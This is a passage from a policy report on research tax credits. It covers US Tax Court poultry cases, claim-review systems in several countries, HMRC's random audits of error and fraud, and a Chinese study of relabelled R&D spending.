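The court therefore treated the QREs for those three years as zero. Under the ordinary 14% formula, this would have helped the company, because a smaller base means a larger credit. The 6% rate prevents a company from gaining by losing its old records.

| Year | QREs claimed | QREs allowed | Credit claimed | 6% of QREs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $16.5 million | $5.1 million | $1.07 million | $307,000 |
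| 2013 | $29.5 million | $7.3 million | $2.87 million | $437,000 |
| 2014 | $17.0 million | $1.9 million | $0.53 million | $115,000 |
| Total | $63.0 million | $14.3 million | $4.47 million | $859,000 |

The last column doesn't include any reduction the company must accept to keep its full deduction for the same costs. On these figures, its credit falls by about four-fifths, and the lower rate explains only a small part of that. At 6%, the full $63 million would still have produced about $3.8 million, so the company lost far more by failing to prove its trials.

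### Penalties and reliance on advisers

The IRS can charge a penalty of 20% of the tax a person underpaid through negligence or a substantial understatement. A taxpayer can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Relying on an adviser is enough if the adviser was competent and the taxpayer supplied accurate information and followed the advice.

Mark Betz and Gary George both relied on alliantgroup, but only Betz had to pay penalties. The U.S. Tax Court upheld three years of penalties against Betz and the other owners of Catalytic Products. It said in a footnote that any apparent reliance on alliantgroup was inconsistent with "ordinary business care and prudence".

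In *George*, the IRS quoted that footnote to argue that a taxpayer couldn't rely on alliantgroup in good faith. The U.S. Tax Court said it had never made such a rule, and cancelled penalties of $106,063 for 2014 and $95,256 for 2016. The family's accountants, who had worked with the business for more than 50 years, had recommended alliantgroup, which had open access to the company's books and interviewed staff at every level. The study took three years, and its lead consultant spent 700 to 800 hours on the reports.

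Greaves thought the facts were closer to those of *Suder*, where Vasquez had also cancelled the penalties. Vasquez had pointed out that the credit is complicated and that, from 2010 to 2012, companies reported it to the IRS as an uncertain tax position more often than anything else. Only *Suder*, not *Betz*, had been decided when the Georges relied on the firm. A company that hires the same adviser today has to consider the warning in *Betz*.

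The outcome in *George* means that a study can protect a company from penalties without being good enough to prove its claim. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that alliantgroup's reports contained too little information to show that the company had followed the scientific method. The company failed to prove more than three-quarters of the expenses it had claimed, but paid no penalty on the resulting underpayment of tax. That is fair to an owner who knew the chicken business and left the tax law to specialists, but if it is the usual result, companies have little reason to ask their advisers for a cautious figure.

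### Which records decide cases

One dated document in *George* supported $1.5 million of QREs. In 2014 the company tried giving chicks a mild vaccine before a stronger one, to reduce the side effects. It claimed the feed for flocks under 133 contracts, but its witnesses couldn't say when the trial had started or stopped. The only useful record was a vaccination protocol dated September 2, 2014, which stated that staff were giving the mild vaccine to all the large chickens in a certain area and to some of the small ones. Of the 133 contracts, 24 were for flocks raised after that date, and six of those were for large chickens. The U.S. Tax Court allowed the six. It rejected the other 18 because nobody could tell which of the small chickens had received the vaccine.

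Invoices were less useful. The company had invoices for Vaxxitek, a vaccine it said it had tested at lower doses. But it already knew the full dose worked, so it might have bought the vials for routine use.

The records that persuaded the court showed which birds had received a treatment, when, and how it differed from normal practice. Employees had made most of these records for reasons unrelated to tax. The feed mill needed recipes to mix the feed. The accounts department tracked the cost of each flock's feed because the company paid farmers according to how their results compared with other farmers'. Mistakes in those figures would have affected the farmers' pay. Greaves believed the recipes when they conflicted with what witnesses remembered.

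He still needed the witnesses to explain that the company was running an experiment, because a recipe with a number in the 800s shows only what a flock ate. Testimony worked best when it explained an existing record, as it did for the vaccine and antibiotic. There was no such record for the Vaxxitek trials, and three employees gave different accounts of when those trials had taken place.

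## How do other countries check research claims?

In the United States, the IRS decides both whether a company's work was research and how much of the cost counts. It normally does this after the company files its return, although a pre-filing agreement can settle some questions earlier. Some other governments have a technical specialist or a research agency judge the work and leave the costs to the tax office. Some also decide before they pay anything, or even before the work begins.

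### Britain: the company's own expert

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, checks research claims much as the IRS does. A company claims relief on its tax return, and HMRC may then open an enquiry. But the British definition of research is stricter in one respect. The government's guidelines, reproduced on page *CIRD81910* of HMRC's staff manual, require a project to seek an advance in a field's overall knowledge or capability. A company that works out something new only to itself doesn't qualify unless the answer was hard for outsiders to find, for example because a rival was keeping it secret. The US Treasury dropped a similar requirement in 2004.

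The project must also involve an uncertainty that a "competent professional working in the field" couldn't readily resolve. The guidelines illustrate this with a company developing a DVD player. Its market research doesn't count, but testing a series of prototypes does. The company then gives copies of the final prototype to consumers, which doesn't count, and some of them complain about the noise. Fixing the noise with a routine adjustment isn't research, but if the engineers can't readily see how to fix it, the research starts again.

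The British rules cover more support work than the US credit does. Clerical, security and personnel work can count to the extent that the company does it for the research project, whereas the US credit excludes the wages of payroll staff altogether.

A company must send HMRC a form describing its projects on or before the day it files its return, or HMRC will reject the claim. According to HMRC's *Additional information you must submit before you claim*, the company must explain what people in the field already knew, what advance it wanted to make, what was uncertain and how it tried to resolve the uncertainty. It must also name a senior employee responsible for the claim and any outside agents who worked on it.

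HMRC requires a company with up to three projects to describe them all. A company with more must describe at least three, and enough to cover half of its qualifying spending, but need not describe more than ten. If a company spread £100 million evenly over 2,000 projects, HMRC would get descriptions of ten projects worth £500,000 in total, or 0.5% of the claim. In Section G of the American form, the company would list 50 projects, covering 2.5% of the spending, but would not explain what was uncertain.

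The company relies on a competent professional, often one of its own engineers, to say whether the project sought an advance. HMRC's *Importance of a competent professional (part 3)* expects this person to understand the relevant science, know the current state of the field and have a successful record in it. For example, Ben is an award-winning director of a wholesale business that is building a computerised stock system. His expertise is in wholesaling, so he can't judge whether the software is an advance, but the IT professionals building it may be able to. HMRC has reduced some claims to zero because no competent professional had identified an advance.

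HMRC gives "due weight" to the professional's opinion and normally accepts a legitimate one even if other experts might disagree. Its own staff are poorly placed to challenge these opinions. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) record officials telling companies and advisers at a March 2026 meeting that caseworkers "are not held out to be competent professionals" and that their job is to test the evidence against the rules. HMRC has a panel of six outside experts, in fields including AI, but the panel doesn't help with enquiries or see company records. In software cases, caseworkers can consult HMRC's own IT specialists. One questioner put the wait for these specialists at three to four months, and HMRC acknowledged that their capacity was limited.

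Officials also decided against referring difficult science to a sector specialist for now, because they thought it would be a disproportionate use of resources. That is reasonable for small claims. But the British definition depends on what a whole field knows, and a caseworker who doesn't know the field can spot a missing explanation more easily than a confident, well-written one that is wrong. The mandatory form has no question about who the competent professional was, though HMRC said it would consider adding one.

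### Canada: one reviewer for the work, another for the costs

Canada also checks most claims after the work is done, but it has different people review the work and the spending. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *The SR&ED Review Process* (2025), a guide to the country's tax incentive for scientific research and experimental development, a research and technology advisor decides whether the work is eligible and a financial reviewer examines the expenses. Some claims get only a financial review.

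The advisor writes a report on each project, and the financial reviewer uses it to adjust the costs. Suppose a company claims $2 million for four projects of equal cost and the advisor rejects one. The financial reviewer removes that project's $500,000 and checks whether the company can support the other $1.5 million with payroll records, contracts and receipts. The advisor has already decided whether the chemistry was new, so the financial reviewer only has to decide accounting questions, such as whether a bonus counts as wages.

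The two jobs overlap when an employee splits her time between research and routine work, because someone has to identify the research tasks before anyone can calculate their cost. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Financial Claim Review Manual* therefore tells the financial reviewer to coordinate with the advisor at 11 of the 13 steps in a review, from initial planning to the final letter.

The reviewers interview people who did or supervised the work, and may tour the premises, usually by video. Interviews don't replace records, and the agency prefers dated documents about the specific work. It also accepts photographs, scrap material and the logs in which software engineers record each change to their code. These logs are useful evidence of who did what and when, because engineers make them to keep track of the program, much as the feed mill in the American poultry case kept recipes to mix the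 feed.

A company can't withdraw a claim once the agency has selected it for review. This discourages companies from making speculative claims and dropping them if anyone asks questions. If a company won't supply information, the reviewers can ask its clients or contractors.

The agency aims to finish claims that may lead to a cash refund within 60 days if it accepts them as filed and within 180 days if it reviews them. It has set no target for other claims.

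### Australia: two agencies

Australia divides the work between its industry department and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). A company registers its research activities with the department and then claims a tax offset from the ATO. According to the ATO's *Joint administration*, the department checks whether the activities are eligible, while the ATO checks the offset and the expenses.

The ATO's *About the R&D tax incentive program* explains that a registration number means only that the department has received a complete application, not that it has approved the claim. Either agency may still examine the claim, before or after payment. A company that wants a decision can ask the department for an advance finding.

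If the industry body finds that an activity wasn't research, the tax office has to accept that finding. But Grant Thornton reports a tribunal decision that the tax commissioner can judge the activities himself when the industry body hasn't made a determination.

Two years after the end of each financial year, the tax office must also publish how much research spending each company claimed. Outsiders can then compare a company's public statements about its research with the figure it gave the tax office and had to be ready to defend.

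### Royal Wins: thousands of simulations and no hypothesis

Royal Wins, an Australian company, ran a platform for betting on games of skill. It registered its development work for 2015/16 on 5 September 2016, and the industry body accepted the registration the next day. A second registration, for 2016/17, took six days. In March 2018 the tax office referred both years to the industry body, which found in October that none of the work was eligible.

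The company asked a tribunal to overturn the finding. *Royal Wins Pty Ltd and Innovation and Science Australia* (Molloy, 2020) explains that Australian law requires a core research activity to be an experiment whose outcome nobody could know in advance from existing knowledge. The work must proceed from a hypothesis to experiment, observation and evaluation, and lead to logical conclusions. Other activities qualify only if they support a qualifying core activity.

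Royal Wins wanted to keep its games neither too easy nor too hard, and to control the share of stakes that players won back. It produced many simulations in spreadsheets and code, and ran each scenario thousands or hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody disputed that it had done a lot of work, but its records didn't show what it had done in each year, which hypothesis it was testing or what it had concluded. Shlomo Berkovsky, a computer scientist who gave evidence for the industry body, said he could generally follow the project but couldn't understand every decision in the simulations, because the code contained almost no explanatory notes.

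The company replied that industrial research needn't look like university research. Molloy saw some merit in this argument, as Berkovsky had, but still required documents showing a systematic progression from hypothesis to conclusion. The company lost in October 2020, four years after its first registration. A simulation file can show that a programmer changed a setting and reran the game, but without a note of what the programmer expected to learn, it is hard to tell an experiment from ordinary fine-tuning.

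A later tribunal was less strict about paperwork. According to PwC, it observed that no statute requires records made at the time of the work, and that the industry body's expectations might keep small businesses from getting the offset. The company, which had a mental health project, still lost. The tax office still describes such records as required, and a company without them would be unwise to rely on the tribunal's remark.

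### Germany, the Netherlands and Norway: approval before payment

Germany has offered a research allowance since 2020. A company first describes its project to the Bescheinigungsstelle Forschungszulage, a certification body that works for the federal research ministry. If the body certifies the project as research, the tax office has to accept that decision and checks only the wages and other costs. The company can apply for the certificate before, during or after the project, but it needs the certificate before it can receive the money.

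Under the Dutch scheme, the WBSO, an employer has to apply to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency before the period in which it will do the work. The agency decides which projects qualify and approves a number of research hours, and the employer then pays less payroll tax. Staff must record their hours on each project, and the employer reports the total after the year ends. If the agency approved 5,000 hours and the staff worked 3,000, the employer has to repay the benefit for the other 2,000. If they worked 6,000, the employer gets nothing for the extra 1,000.

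OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power included a planned quantity, like the first half of this arrangement, but had no equivalent of the second half, in which the employer tells an agency what it delivered and the agency can inspect the records.

In Norway's SkatteFUNN scheme, the Research Council of Norway approves projects and the tax administration handles the deduction. A company can apply during the year it does the work. It reports its progress to the council, and its auditor has to confirm the costs before the company claims them. The council has already judged whether the project is research, so the auditor's task is much closer to ordinary accounting.

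### Optional approval in Canada and Britain

Canada added a similar option in April 2026. A business with less than $25 million in annual gross income can now ask for approval before it begins a project. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Pre-claim approval* promises a decision within eight weeks. A business can submit up to three projects, and an approval lasts for up to three years.

In Canada, a technical advisor considers what is already known, what is uncertain and what experiments the business plans. New claimants must attend a meeting, which is expected to last two to five hours, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *After you apply*. Applicants also explain how they will track staff time and keep records during the project, according to the agency's *Complete your application*. The business can't formally object to a refusal, but it can change the plan and apply again, or do the work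 and file an ordinary claim.

Approval confirms only that the planned work meets the definition of research. The business still files a claim after doing the work, and the Canada Revenue Agency may still review the expenses. The agency aims to finish that review in 90 days instead of 180 if the claim contains only approved projects. According to its *After you claim*, the 90-day target no longer applies if any project differs materially from the approved plan.

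Britain has offered advance assurance for longer, but few companies apply. Its original service is for small companies claiming for the first time and covers their first three accounting periods. ICAEW (2025), the accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports that 80 of 11,500 eligible claimants applied in 2023/24, or fewer than 1%.

The government asked what discourages companies from seeking HMRC's approval before they claim, and HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) summarises the 110 responses. Respondents blamed the narrow eligibility rules, the paperwork and long waits. Some thought applying gave HMRC an early chance to refuse them. Most preferred to get an answer after the work had started but before they filed a claim. Many small companies saw limited use in asking before they began, because their projects kept changing. Many of the respondents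 were tax advisers, who earn money from the present system, but their complaint about changing plans is serious.

HMRC responded with a pilot that runs until May 2027. A small or medium-sized company can apply twice, each time asking one question about one project, such as whether it meets the definition of research. According to HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*, the target is 40 days and companies can't appeal. A large AI developer couldn't use the British pilot or the Canadian scheme.

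| Country | Who judges the work | Who checks the costs | When the work is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | IRS examiner, sometimes with an IRS engineer | IRS examiner | Usually after filing |
| United Kingdom | HMRC caseworker, starting from the company's expert | HMRC caseworker | After filing; earlier on request for smaller companies |
| Canada | Tax agency's technical advisor | Tax agency's financial reviewer | After filing; before the work on request for smaller businesses |
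| Australia | Industry body and department | Tax office | Usually after registration; earlier on request |
| Germany | Certification body | Tax office | Before payment, at any stage of the work |
| Netherlands | Enterprise agency | Enterprise agency for hours; tax authority for payroll tax | Before the work |
| Norway | Research council | Company's auditor and tax administration | Before the deduction, sometimes during the work |

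### One software project under two systems

Suppose a small software firm plans a year's work costing 1 million, in Canadian dollars or pounds. It budgets 600,000 for a new way to steer hundreds of warehouse robots without collisions, and 400,000 for an ordinary dashboard for customers to watch them. The managing director thinks all of it is research. In May, when the engineers have spent 250,000 on the steering problem, the main customer cancels its order. The engineers work on the dashboard for the rest of the year.

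The correct claim is 250,000. The British guidelines count abandoned research until work on the uncertainty stops. Suppose Canada's reviewers do the same.

In Canada the firm asks for approval before it starts, treating the steering system and the dashboard as separate projects. The advisor approves the steering system and refuses the dashboard, so the firm knows before it spends anything that the dashboard won't earn a credit. It has also had to plan how it will record its engineers' time.

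But the advisor approved a plan that the firm abandons in May. The agency encourages businesses to contact it about material changes. If the firm says nothing and claims the full 600,000 at the end of the year, the approval doesn't reveal the extra 350,000. A financial reviewer could find it in the time records, but only if the agency selects the claim for review.

In Britain the firm spends the money without seeking assurance, then claims for the full £1 million and describes the work on HMRC's form. If a caseworker opens an enquiry, she can ask about the whole year at once. The engineers' records would show that the dashboard was routine and the experiments stopped in May, and HMRC would cut the claim by £750,000. British relief is worth at least £15 for every £100 of qualifying spending, so the firm would get £37,500 instead of the £150,000 it had budgeted for. If HMRC doesn't open an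 enquiry, the firm keeps the other £112,500.

Now suppose a university had published a good solution to the steering problem a year earlier, and the firm's engineers hadn't read it. The reviewer's expertise matters more here than the timing of the review. Canada's technical advisor has a fair chance of knowing about the publication, or of asking the right question, whether she sees the project in January or the following year. A British caseworker would probably depend on the firm's own competent professional, who had missed the publication.

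An early application also makes it harder for a firm to change its account of the research later. Once it has filed its question and planned experiments, it can't easily present a troublesome software bug as the research problem it had meant to study all along. In the American poultry case, Greaves had to ask whether the research or the research credit study came first, which a dated application would have shown.

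### What each design costs

Approval in advance takes up experts' time on projects that companies may later change or drop. It can also delay the work. If the software firm's engineers sat idle for eight weeks awaiting an answer, the delay would cost the firm about 154,000. Most firms would find their engineers other work, but a team in a fast-moving field might have changed its plan by the time the answer came. Requiring every company to apply would put even those whose claims were never in doubt through the same review and possible delay, while a voluntary scheme may attract very few companies, as in Britain.

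Checking afterwards lets companies start at once and lets the authority concentrate on suspicious claims. HMRC aims to process 85% of claims within 40 days, and it met that target in every month of 2025–26. But it can process a claim without examining it, so a company may learn much later that it misunderstood the rules. By then it has spent the money, and it's too late to record what its engineers were trying to find out. Australia's tax office, for example, referred Royal Wins's case in March 2018, after both of the years in question had ended.

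Dividing the work between specialists can also take more time and staff. Australia's industry body took more than six months to reach its first finding on Royal Wins after the tax office referred the case. Canada avoids this kind of handover by keeping both reviewers in one agency, but it still needs two people to examine a claim that a single IRS examiner might handle.

The Dutch arrangement handles abandoned plans best because every employer has to report the hours its staff worked. However, it requires two rounds of administration and many timesheets, which can be wrong. If an engineer records a day of dashboard work under the approved steering project, the totals still add up, and an inspector would have to compare the timesheet with the code the engineer wrote that day to find the error.

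## How often are claims wrong, and how much spending is relabelled as research?

No tax authority can examine every claim closely, so Britain's HMRC has tried to estimate how many are wrong by auditing random samples. It concluded that about half of small and medium-sized companies' research claims in 2020–21 were at least partly wrong, and that the errors came to about a quarter of the money.

Some relabelled spending would pass even a perfect audit. Economists look for it in other ways, for example by studying firms that report just enough research to qualify for a tax cut.

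### Mistakes, fraud and relabelling

A company can overstate its research by mistake, as the software firm did when its managing director thought a routine dashboard counted as research. It can also lie, for example by describing experiments that never took place. HMRC classifies a claim as fraudulent only if a caseworker finds evidence that the company deliberately misrepresented its circumstances, so it probably records some lies as mistakes in its statistics.

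Relabelling can be legal. Suppose a company has always recorded £300,000 of its engineers' time as product support. A new adviser notices that the engineers spend that time comparing designs to resolve a technical uncertainty, so the company starts reporting it as research. If the adviser is right, an auditor should accept the change. But the engineers are doing the same work as before, so the government is paying for work that would have happened anyway.

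If the same company claims for £1 million in total and a caseworker removes £100,000 of routine maintenance, the error rate is 10%. The £300,000 doesn't count as an error. A government needs other evidence to know how much extra research it gets for its money.

The distinction is less clear for borderline work. If an engineer tries two settings before picking one, a generous adviser may call that an experiment, while a strict caseworker may call it routine, so whether the relabelled spending counts as an error depends on who reviews the claim.

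### Why the sample has to be random

In 2023–24, 77% of HMRC's checks on research claims led to a correction, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). That rate can't be assumed to hold for all claims, since HMRC checked only about one in six and chose most of those because they looked risky.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 1,000 look suspicious. If 80% of those and 10% of the others are wrong, 1,700 claims are wrong, or 17% of the total. An authority that checked only the suspicious claims would find an error rate of 80%.

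Court cases are an even worse guide, because they include only claims that the tax authority challenged and the two sides failed to settle.

An authority that doesn't take a random sample can also guess too low. HMRC originally put error and fraud in 2020–21 at 3.6% of the money claimed. It then randomly selected 500 of that year's claims from small and medium-sized companies and had compliance officers audit each one in full (HMRC 2023). Once 97% of the audits were finished, HMRC extrapolated the results to all such companies. It estimated large businesses' errors separately, because it assigns each one a manager and thought it already knew their claims well.

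| Error and fraud, 2020–21 | Earlier estimate | Estimate after random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme for small and medium-sized companies | £303 million (5.5%) | £1.04 billion (24.4%) |
| Expenditure credit, mainly for large companies | £33 million (0.9%) | £90 million (3.6%) |
| Both | £336 million (3.6%) | £1.13 billion (16.7%) |

Random audits can also be wrong, because they rely on the decisions of HMRC's caseworkers, who aren't experts in the research and can miss a bad claim or reject a good one. HMRC has increased its estimates of error to allow for errors that caseworkers missed, but good claims that they wrongly rejected also raise the estimates.

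### Who gets it wrong

In the random audits, HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims, and these accounted for less than 5% of the money claimed. A second round of audits, on claims from 2021–22, gave similar results. In that round, 49% of claims were correct, 21% included some research but asked for too much, and 30% included no qualifying research.

Companies that spent more on research made fewer mistakes. Among companies that spent over £1 million on research, 75% of claims in the second round were entirely correct, and errors came to 12% of the value. For companies that spent between £100,000 and £250,000, errors came to 43%. First-time claimants got 64% of the value wrong, compared with 21% for companies that had claimed before. In hotels and catering, errors came to 91% of the value, possibly because most restaurants don't do research.

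HMRC used to infer the error rate for the largest businesses from its general estimate of how much corporation tax large businesses fail to pay. For 2023–24, experienced caseworkers instead did desk reviews of 106 randomly selected claims from this group, and the estimate rose to 1.3%, from 0.8% the year before. A large AI developer would belong to this group. The low rate may reflect competent tax departments, but caseworkers are also less likely to find the flaw in a well-written claim in a desk review than in a full audit.

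### Agents who take a share of the refund

HMRC uses an imaginary restaurant to illustrate the trouble with agents. An agent who knows little about the business asks a few questions and suggests that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief and pays the agent £1,600 of it. A year later HMRC rejects the claim and asks for the £4,000 back with interest. Unless the agent returns the fee, the restaurant loses £1,600 plus the interest.

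An agent on these terms earns more from a larger claim and may lose nothing if HMRC later rejects it. Until April 2024, agents could also have HMRC send them the client's payment, so a client might not see how much had been claimed in its name. HMRC reports that more than 90% of claims that were fraudulent or showed some signs of fraud used such arrangements. Many honest companies may have used them too, so this doesn't mean that most claims using them were fraudulent.

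The random audits provide surprisingly weak evidence against specialist research agents as a group. In the first round, errors came to 25% of the value of claims for companies that used a specialist and 24% for the rest. In the second round, the figures were 28% and 21%. More than 90% of claimants have an agent of some kind, so presumably many of the rest used a general accountant.

For companies that spent £100,000 to £250,000, the rates were 34% with a specialist and 31% without one in the first round, but 57% and 11% in the second. Each group probably contained too few audited claims to give a stable figure, since agents are unlikely to have got that much worse in a year.

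HMRC also didn't separate agents by how they charge, so these comparisons can't show what difference a percentage fee makes. It found that agents who belonged to a professional body had about as many wrong claims as other agents, but a smaller share of the money they claimed was wrong.

### What changed after the reforms

HMRC had about 100 people working on research claims in 2020–21 and more than 500 by late 2024. Since August 2023 it has required every claimant to file digitally and describe its projects on a form. Before then, about half of claimants sent nothing to explain their claims. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *R&D compliance activity and new compliance measures* (2023) reports that the failure rate on the new form was 45% at first and about 15% by November 2023.

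First-time claimants must now also notify HMRC within six months of the end of the accounting period. HMRC stopped paying credits to agents, with a few exceptions, and wrote to about 7,500 care home companies to explain what counts as research. The government made the scheme for smaller companies less generous from April 2023, which reduced the reward for a bad claim.

The latest random audits cover 350 claims that companies filed between November 2023 and February 2024. Caseworkers had finished checking 334 of them and found something wrong in 109, or 33%. HMRC sampled more large claims this time, so that percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier finding that half of claims were wrong. The estimates by value, from HMRC's annual accounts and its earlier reports, are a better guide.

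| Year | Error and fraud, all reliefs | Schemes for smaller companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | Random audits |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | Random audits |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | Random audits |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |

The 6.4% for 2023–24 amounts to £493 million. HMRC thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%. Even the top of that range is well below the estimates for the first two years, so the improvement is probably real.

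Several reforms happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which one caused the error rate to fall. The number of claims also fell, from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most among companies with less than £20,000 of research spending, and in hospitality and the arts. Many of the companies that stopped claiming probably had no research to claim for. Others may have been honest small firms that found the new paperwork too much trouble, but the error rate can't be used to work out how many.

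The figures for the last two years are projections from earlier audits. HMRC's projection of 7.8% for 2023–24 turned out to be too high. HMRC will probably not have an estimate for 2025–26 based on random audits until its 2028–29 accounts.

The NAO's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General qualified his opinion on HMRC's spending because of error and fraud in research relief and Child Benefit. He has qualified it over research relief every year since 2019–20. But he accepts that getting the error and fraud rate below 1% might cost more than it is worth, and he is considering a higher threshold. A government that hires hundreds of specialists can apparently cut the error rate by more than half in a few years, but not bring it close to zero.

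### Honest claimants

Advisers complained that HMRC was reducing errors in ways that harmed companies with valid claims. In a letter to HMRC, CIOT (2023) accepted that the system had significant fraud and error. But Tax Journal's *Half of R&D claims non-compliant* describes caseworkers issuing standard letters and giving companies little opportunity to discuss or explain their research. The complaint about lack of discussion is serious when the dispute is about whether a problem was technically difficult.

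Complaints to HMRC about its checks on research claims doubled to 423 in 2023–24. HMRC decided 475 complaints that year, including some from the year before, and upheld 207. These figures don't show how many good claims HMRC refused, because a company with a bad claim can still win a complaint about delay or rudeness.

Formal reviews of HMRC's decisions are more relevant. HMRC completed 251 in 2023–24, upholding the original decision in 214, changing it in 33 and cancelling it in fewer than five. The reviewers are separate from the original decision-makers but still work for HMRC. Only one research case reached a tribunal hearing that year, and HMRC won.

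HMRC also points out that it settled 89% of its checks by agreement. Some companies may have agreed because they couldn't afford to argue. A check took 246 days on average, and a company with £4,000 at stake could easily spend more than that on professional help.

*Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, an adviser's article in Taxation, objects that the random audits are catching genuine claims. The sample has to include genuine claims to estimate the error rate. But if about half of the 500 claims in the first round were correct, some 250 companies went through a full audit despite having done nothing wrong.

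### What US inspectors can see

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, has tested one narrow part of the American credit. A business can take the credit against payroll tax only if its gross receipts are under $5 million and it had no gross receipts more than five years ago. TIGTA's *Controls for the Qualified Small Business Payroll Tax Credit Were Updated* (2026) examined 7,297 electronic returns for 2023 from businesses that chose this option, and found 40 that didn't meet the gross receipts requirement. The IRS had allowed these businesses $3.1 million of credit, of which they had already used $1.4 million.

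Forty returns are only about 0.5% of the total, but the inspectors just compared figures that businesses had reported on their returns. They didn't check whether anyone had done any research, so a start-up with $2 million of revenue could have claimed for entirely routine work and passed. The low rate is therefore not evidence that American claims are more accurate than British ones.

The IRS doesn't routinely make even this simple comparison. In an earlier audit, *Processes Are Needed to Identify Small Businesses*, TIGTA found 81 ineligible businesses and recommended in 2018 that the IRS set up a procedure to catch them. The IRS still had no such procedure by April 2026.

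Unused credits cause another problem because companies can carry them forward for years. RSM US's *TIGTA Report suggests changes to R&D credit carryforward exams* describes an audit of companies whose carried-forward credits apparently didn't match their previous returns. Some may have had a good explanation, such as buying another company with unused credits. The IRS agreed to consider these figures when choosing which research claims to examine.

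### How economists detected relabelling in China

Policymakers and economists have worried about relabelling for decades, but it is hard to measure because companies don't usually record what they would otherwise have called the spending. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a tax scheme that made relabelling unusually easy to see.

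The scheme, called InnoCom, reduces the profit tax rate to 15% for firms that meet several conditions, including a minimum ratio of research spending to sales. The normal rate after a 2008 reform was 25%. The minimum ratio was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger firms.

For example, a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million has a research-to-sales ratio of 2.9%, so it pays 25 million in tax. If it relabels 1 million of other expenses as research, the ratio reaches 3% and, provided the firm meets the other conditions, its tax falls to 15 million. The firm saves ten times the amount it relabelled. Under the simplified US credit, an extra $1 million of QREs saves a company only $140,000 at first.

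Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, which covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year. They first counted how many firms reported each ratio of research spending to sales. Firms clustered at the threshold for their size, which was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large firms, and no group clustered at another group's threshold.

Before 2008, foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates and had little reason to join the scheme, and the large ones showed no clear cluster. After the reform removed their special rates, they clustered at 3% too. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the tax cut.

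To estimate how much the scheme had raised reported research, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold and used it to predict what the firms near the threshold would have reported without the tax cut. They estimated that the scheme had raised the average ratio in the affected range by about 25% for large firms in 2011, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

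A cluster at 3% doesn't show whether the extra research is real, since a firm could have reached 3% by hiring more scientists. Under Chinese accounting rules, firms record research as a type of administrative expense, alongside expenses such as office equipment and business travel, but the tax data separated research from the rest. If a firm relabels some of its travel spending as research, its other administrative expenses should fall.

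They did fall abruptly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales. For the firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, that would be 8 million yuan, about a quarter of the 30 million it needs to report.

The researchers also found no sign that firms understated their sales to raise the ratio, or overstated them to get a lower threshold. Firms didn't seem to relabel expenses from outside the administrative category either. Inventing expenses would have been difficult, because the tax authority keeps invoices of transactions between firms.

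The drop in administrative expenses doesn't prove relabelling. Firms choose whether to join the scheme, and those that join may differ from those that don't. Some may really have cut their administration to pay for research, or checked their accounts more carefully and correctly reclassified research they had been counting as administration. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop had such innocent causes, most of their other results hardly changed.

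### How much was relabelled?

To put a number on relabelling, the researchers built a model in which each large firm decides whether to join the scheme and how to reach the threshold. Firms in the model differ in how productive they are, how hard it is for them to expand their research and how much it costs them to get certified. They can also relabel expenses, at a risk of punishment that rises with:

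relabelled share = (reported research − real research) ÷ reported research

The researchers simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until the clusters, the drop in administrative expenses and other patterns resembled those in the tax data. In the version that fitted best, firms in the scheme had relabelled an average of 24.2% of the research they reported. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and it was higher for firms that would have found it expensive to do more research.

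The 24.2% is a share of all the research these firms reported, not of the increase. A rough calculation for the large firm shows that this difference matters. It uses the average relabelled share and the model's median increase in real research, 16.4%.

| Million yuan | Without the tax cut | With the tax cut | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real research | 19.5 | 22.7 | 3.2 |
| Relabelled expenses | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
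| Reported research | 19.5 | 30.0 | 10.5 |

At this firm, about 70% of the reported increase comes from relabelling, although more than three-quarters of the research it reports is real. Checking only whether the firm does research would therefore miss how much the reported increase overstates the tax cut's effect.

### Real research and its benefits

The scheme did produce some real research. In the model, real research spending rose by 10.4% to 29% at most of the firms that joined. Doubling real research raised a firm's productivity by about 9%, within the 2% to 17% range found in earlier studies, mostly of richer countries. The researchers argue that research in China had looked less useful than it was because so much of the reported spending was relabelled.

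Whether the country gained depends on how much firms learn from one another. If they learn nothing, the model implies that the scheme left people slightly worse off, mainly because firms spent money on getting certified and on relabelling. The scheme breaks even if doubling research at every firm that does any would raise each firm's productivity by a further 6.9%. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates of around 20%, which would make the scheme worthwhile despite the relabelling.

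They also simulated what would happen if China replaced InnoCom with a tax credit like the American one. If nobody relabels, the credit loses far less tax revenue to obtain more real research, scoring about 0.15 on their measure of this loss, against 2.5 for InnoCom. But if firms relabel about 24% of their research under the credit too, its score rises to 4.13. The credit is better only if the authorities can keep the relabelled share below about 14%.

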